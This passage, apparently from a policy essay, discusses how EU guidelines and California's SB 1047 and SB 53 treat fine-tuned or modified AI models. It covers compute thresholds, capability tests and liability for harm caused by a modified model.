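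The case against the rules is that the most worrying changes can be among those that need the least compute. Training Guanaco 65B changed a model's behaviour, as removing refusals does, and took at most 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/5,000 of the lowest threshold in the table. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the runs meant to restore missing biological knowledge used no more than 0.06% of the original training compute. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that lower hardware requirements can make harmful training easier.

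The one-third compute threshold fits poorly with the Commission's own basic standard, which is a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a highly capable model's refusals could meet that standard with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. The guidelines call the threshold indicative and allow case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could in theory treat a company that did this as a provider. However, its FAQ presents one third as the condition, and a small company could reasonably rely on that.

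No compute threshold can separate dangerous modifications from harmless ones. A run that removes a model's refusals and one that gives a customer-service chatbot a friendlier tone may use the same model and the same number of tokens and operations. A threshold low enough to include the harmful run would include nearly everyone who fine-tunes. Compute is still a reasonable way to decide who has put enough work into a model that they should document it as a new one.

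### Other measures

Legislators could instead base legal thresholds on what a model can do. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft of SB 1047 defined a "hazardous capability" as one that makes certain catastrophic harms significantly easier to cause. The definition included abilities that appear only after fine-tuning. The European Commission is also looking for criteria other than compute, especially ones that smaller companies can use easily. It may consider benchmarks when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. It can already designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

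Capability tests suit the problem better than compute thresholds but are harder to carry out. A modifier can estimate compute before training but can only test the modified model afterwards. Tests for biological or cyber risks need experts and sometimes secret material, which a small company doesn't have. Requiring these tests for minor changes, such as to a model's tone, would make little sense.

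The original developer is better placed to do this work. SB 1047 would have required developers to explain how their tests accounted for fine-tuning and other modifications, and OpenAI did something similar voluntarily with gpt-oss. One set of tests by the company with the most money and knowledge could cover many cheap modifications that nobody would report. However, the tests can't anticipate every dataset or method, and SB 1047 would have required them only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of such models today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027.

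A legal threshold could also depend on the kind of change made to a model. SB 1047's definition of a modification mentioned "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse", and legislators could impose a duty on anyone who sells or hosts a model modified in this way, whatever the training cost. They would have to decide how to treat people who accidentally weaken safeguards by fine-tuning on harmless data.

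### Who answers for harm

An exemption from a developer's duties doesn't necessarily protect a modifier from being sued. The Commission says its guidelines don't affect other EU laws, including those on liability. SB 53's duties likewise apply in addition to other laws. SB 53's civil penalties are at most $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can seek them, so a person harmed by a modified model would have to sue under general law.

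If a modified model causes harm, the person who modified it is the obvious one to sue, but they may be anonymous or have no money. A victim who sued the original developer would have to show why it should be liable for a change it didn't make. SB 1047 would have given victims a clearer argument, since the developer's duty of care extended to at least some modified versions. The European Commission justifies its threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change systemic risk. This suggests that providers of systemic-risk models should foresee smaller modifications, although the Commission doesn't say so directly.

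California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. In the act, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which would be very difficult to do for people training models on a graphics card at home.
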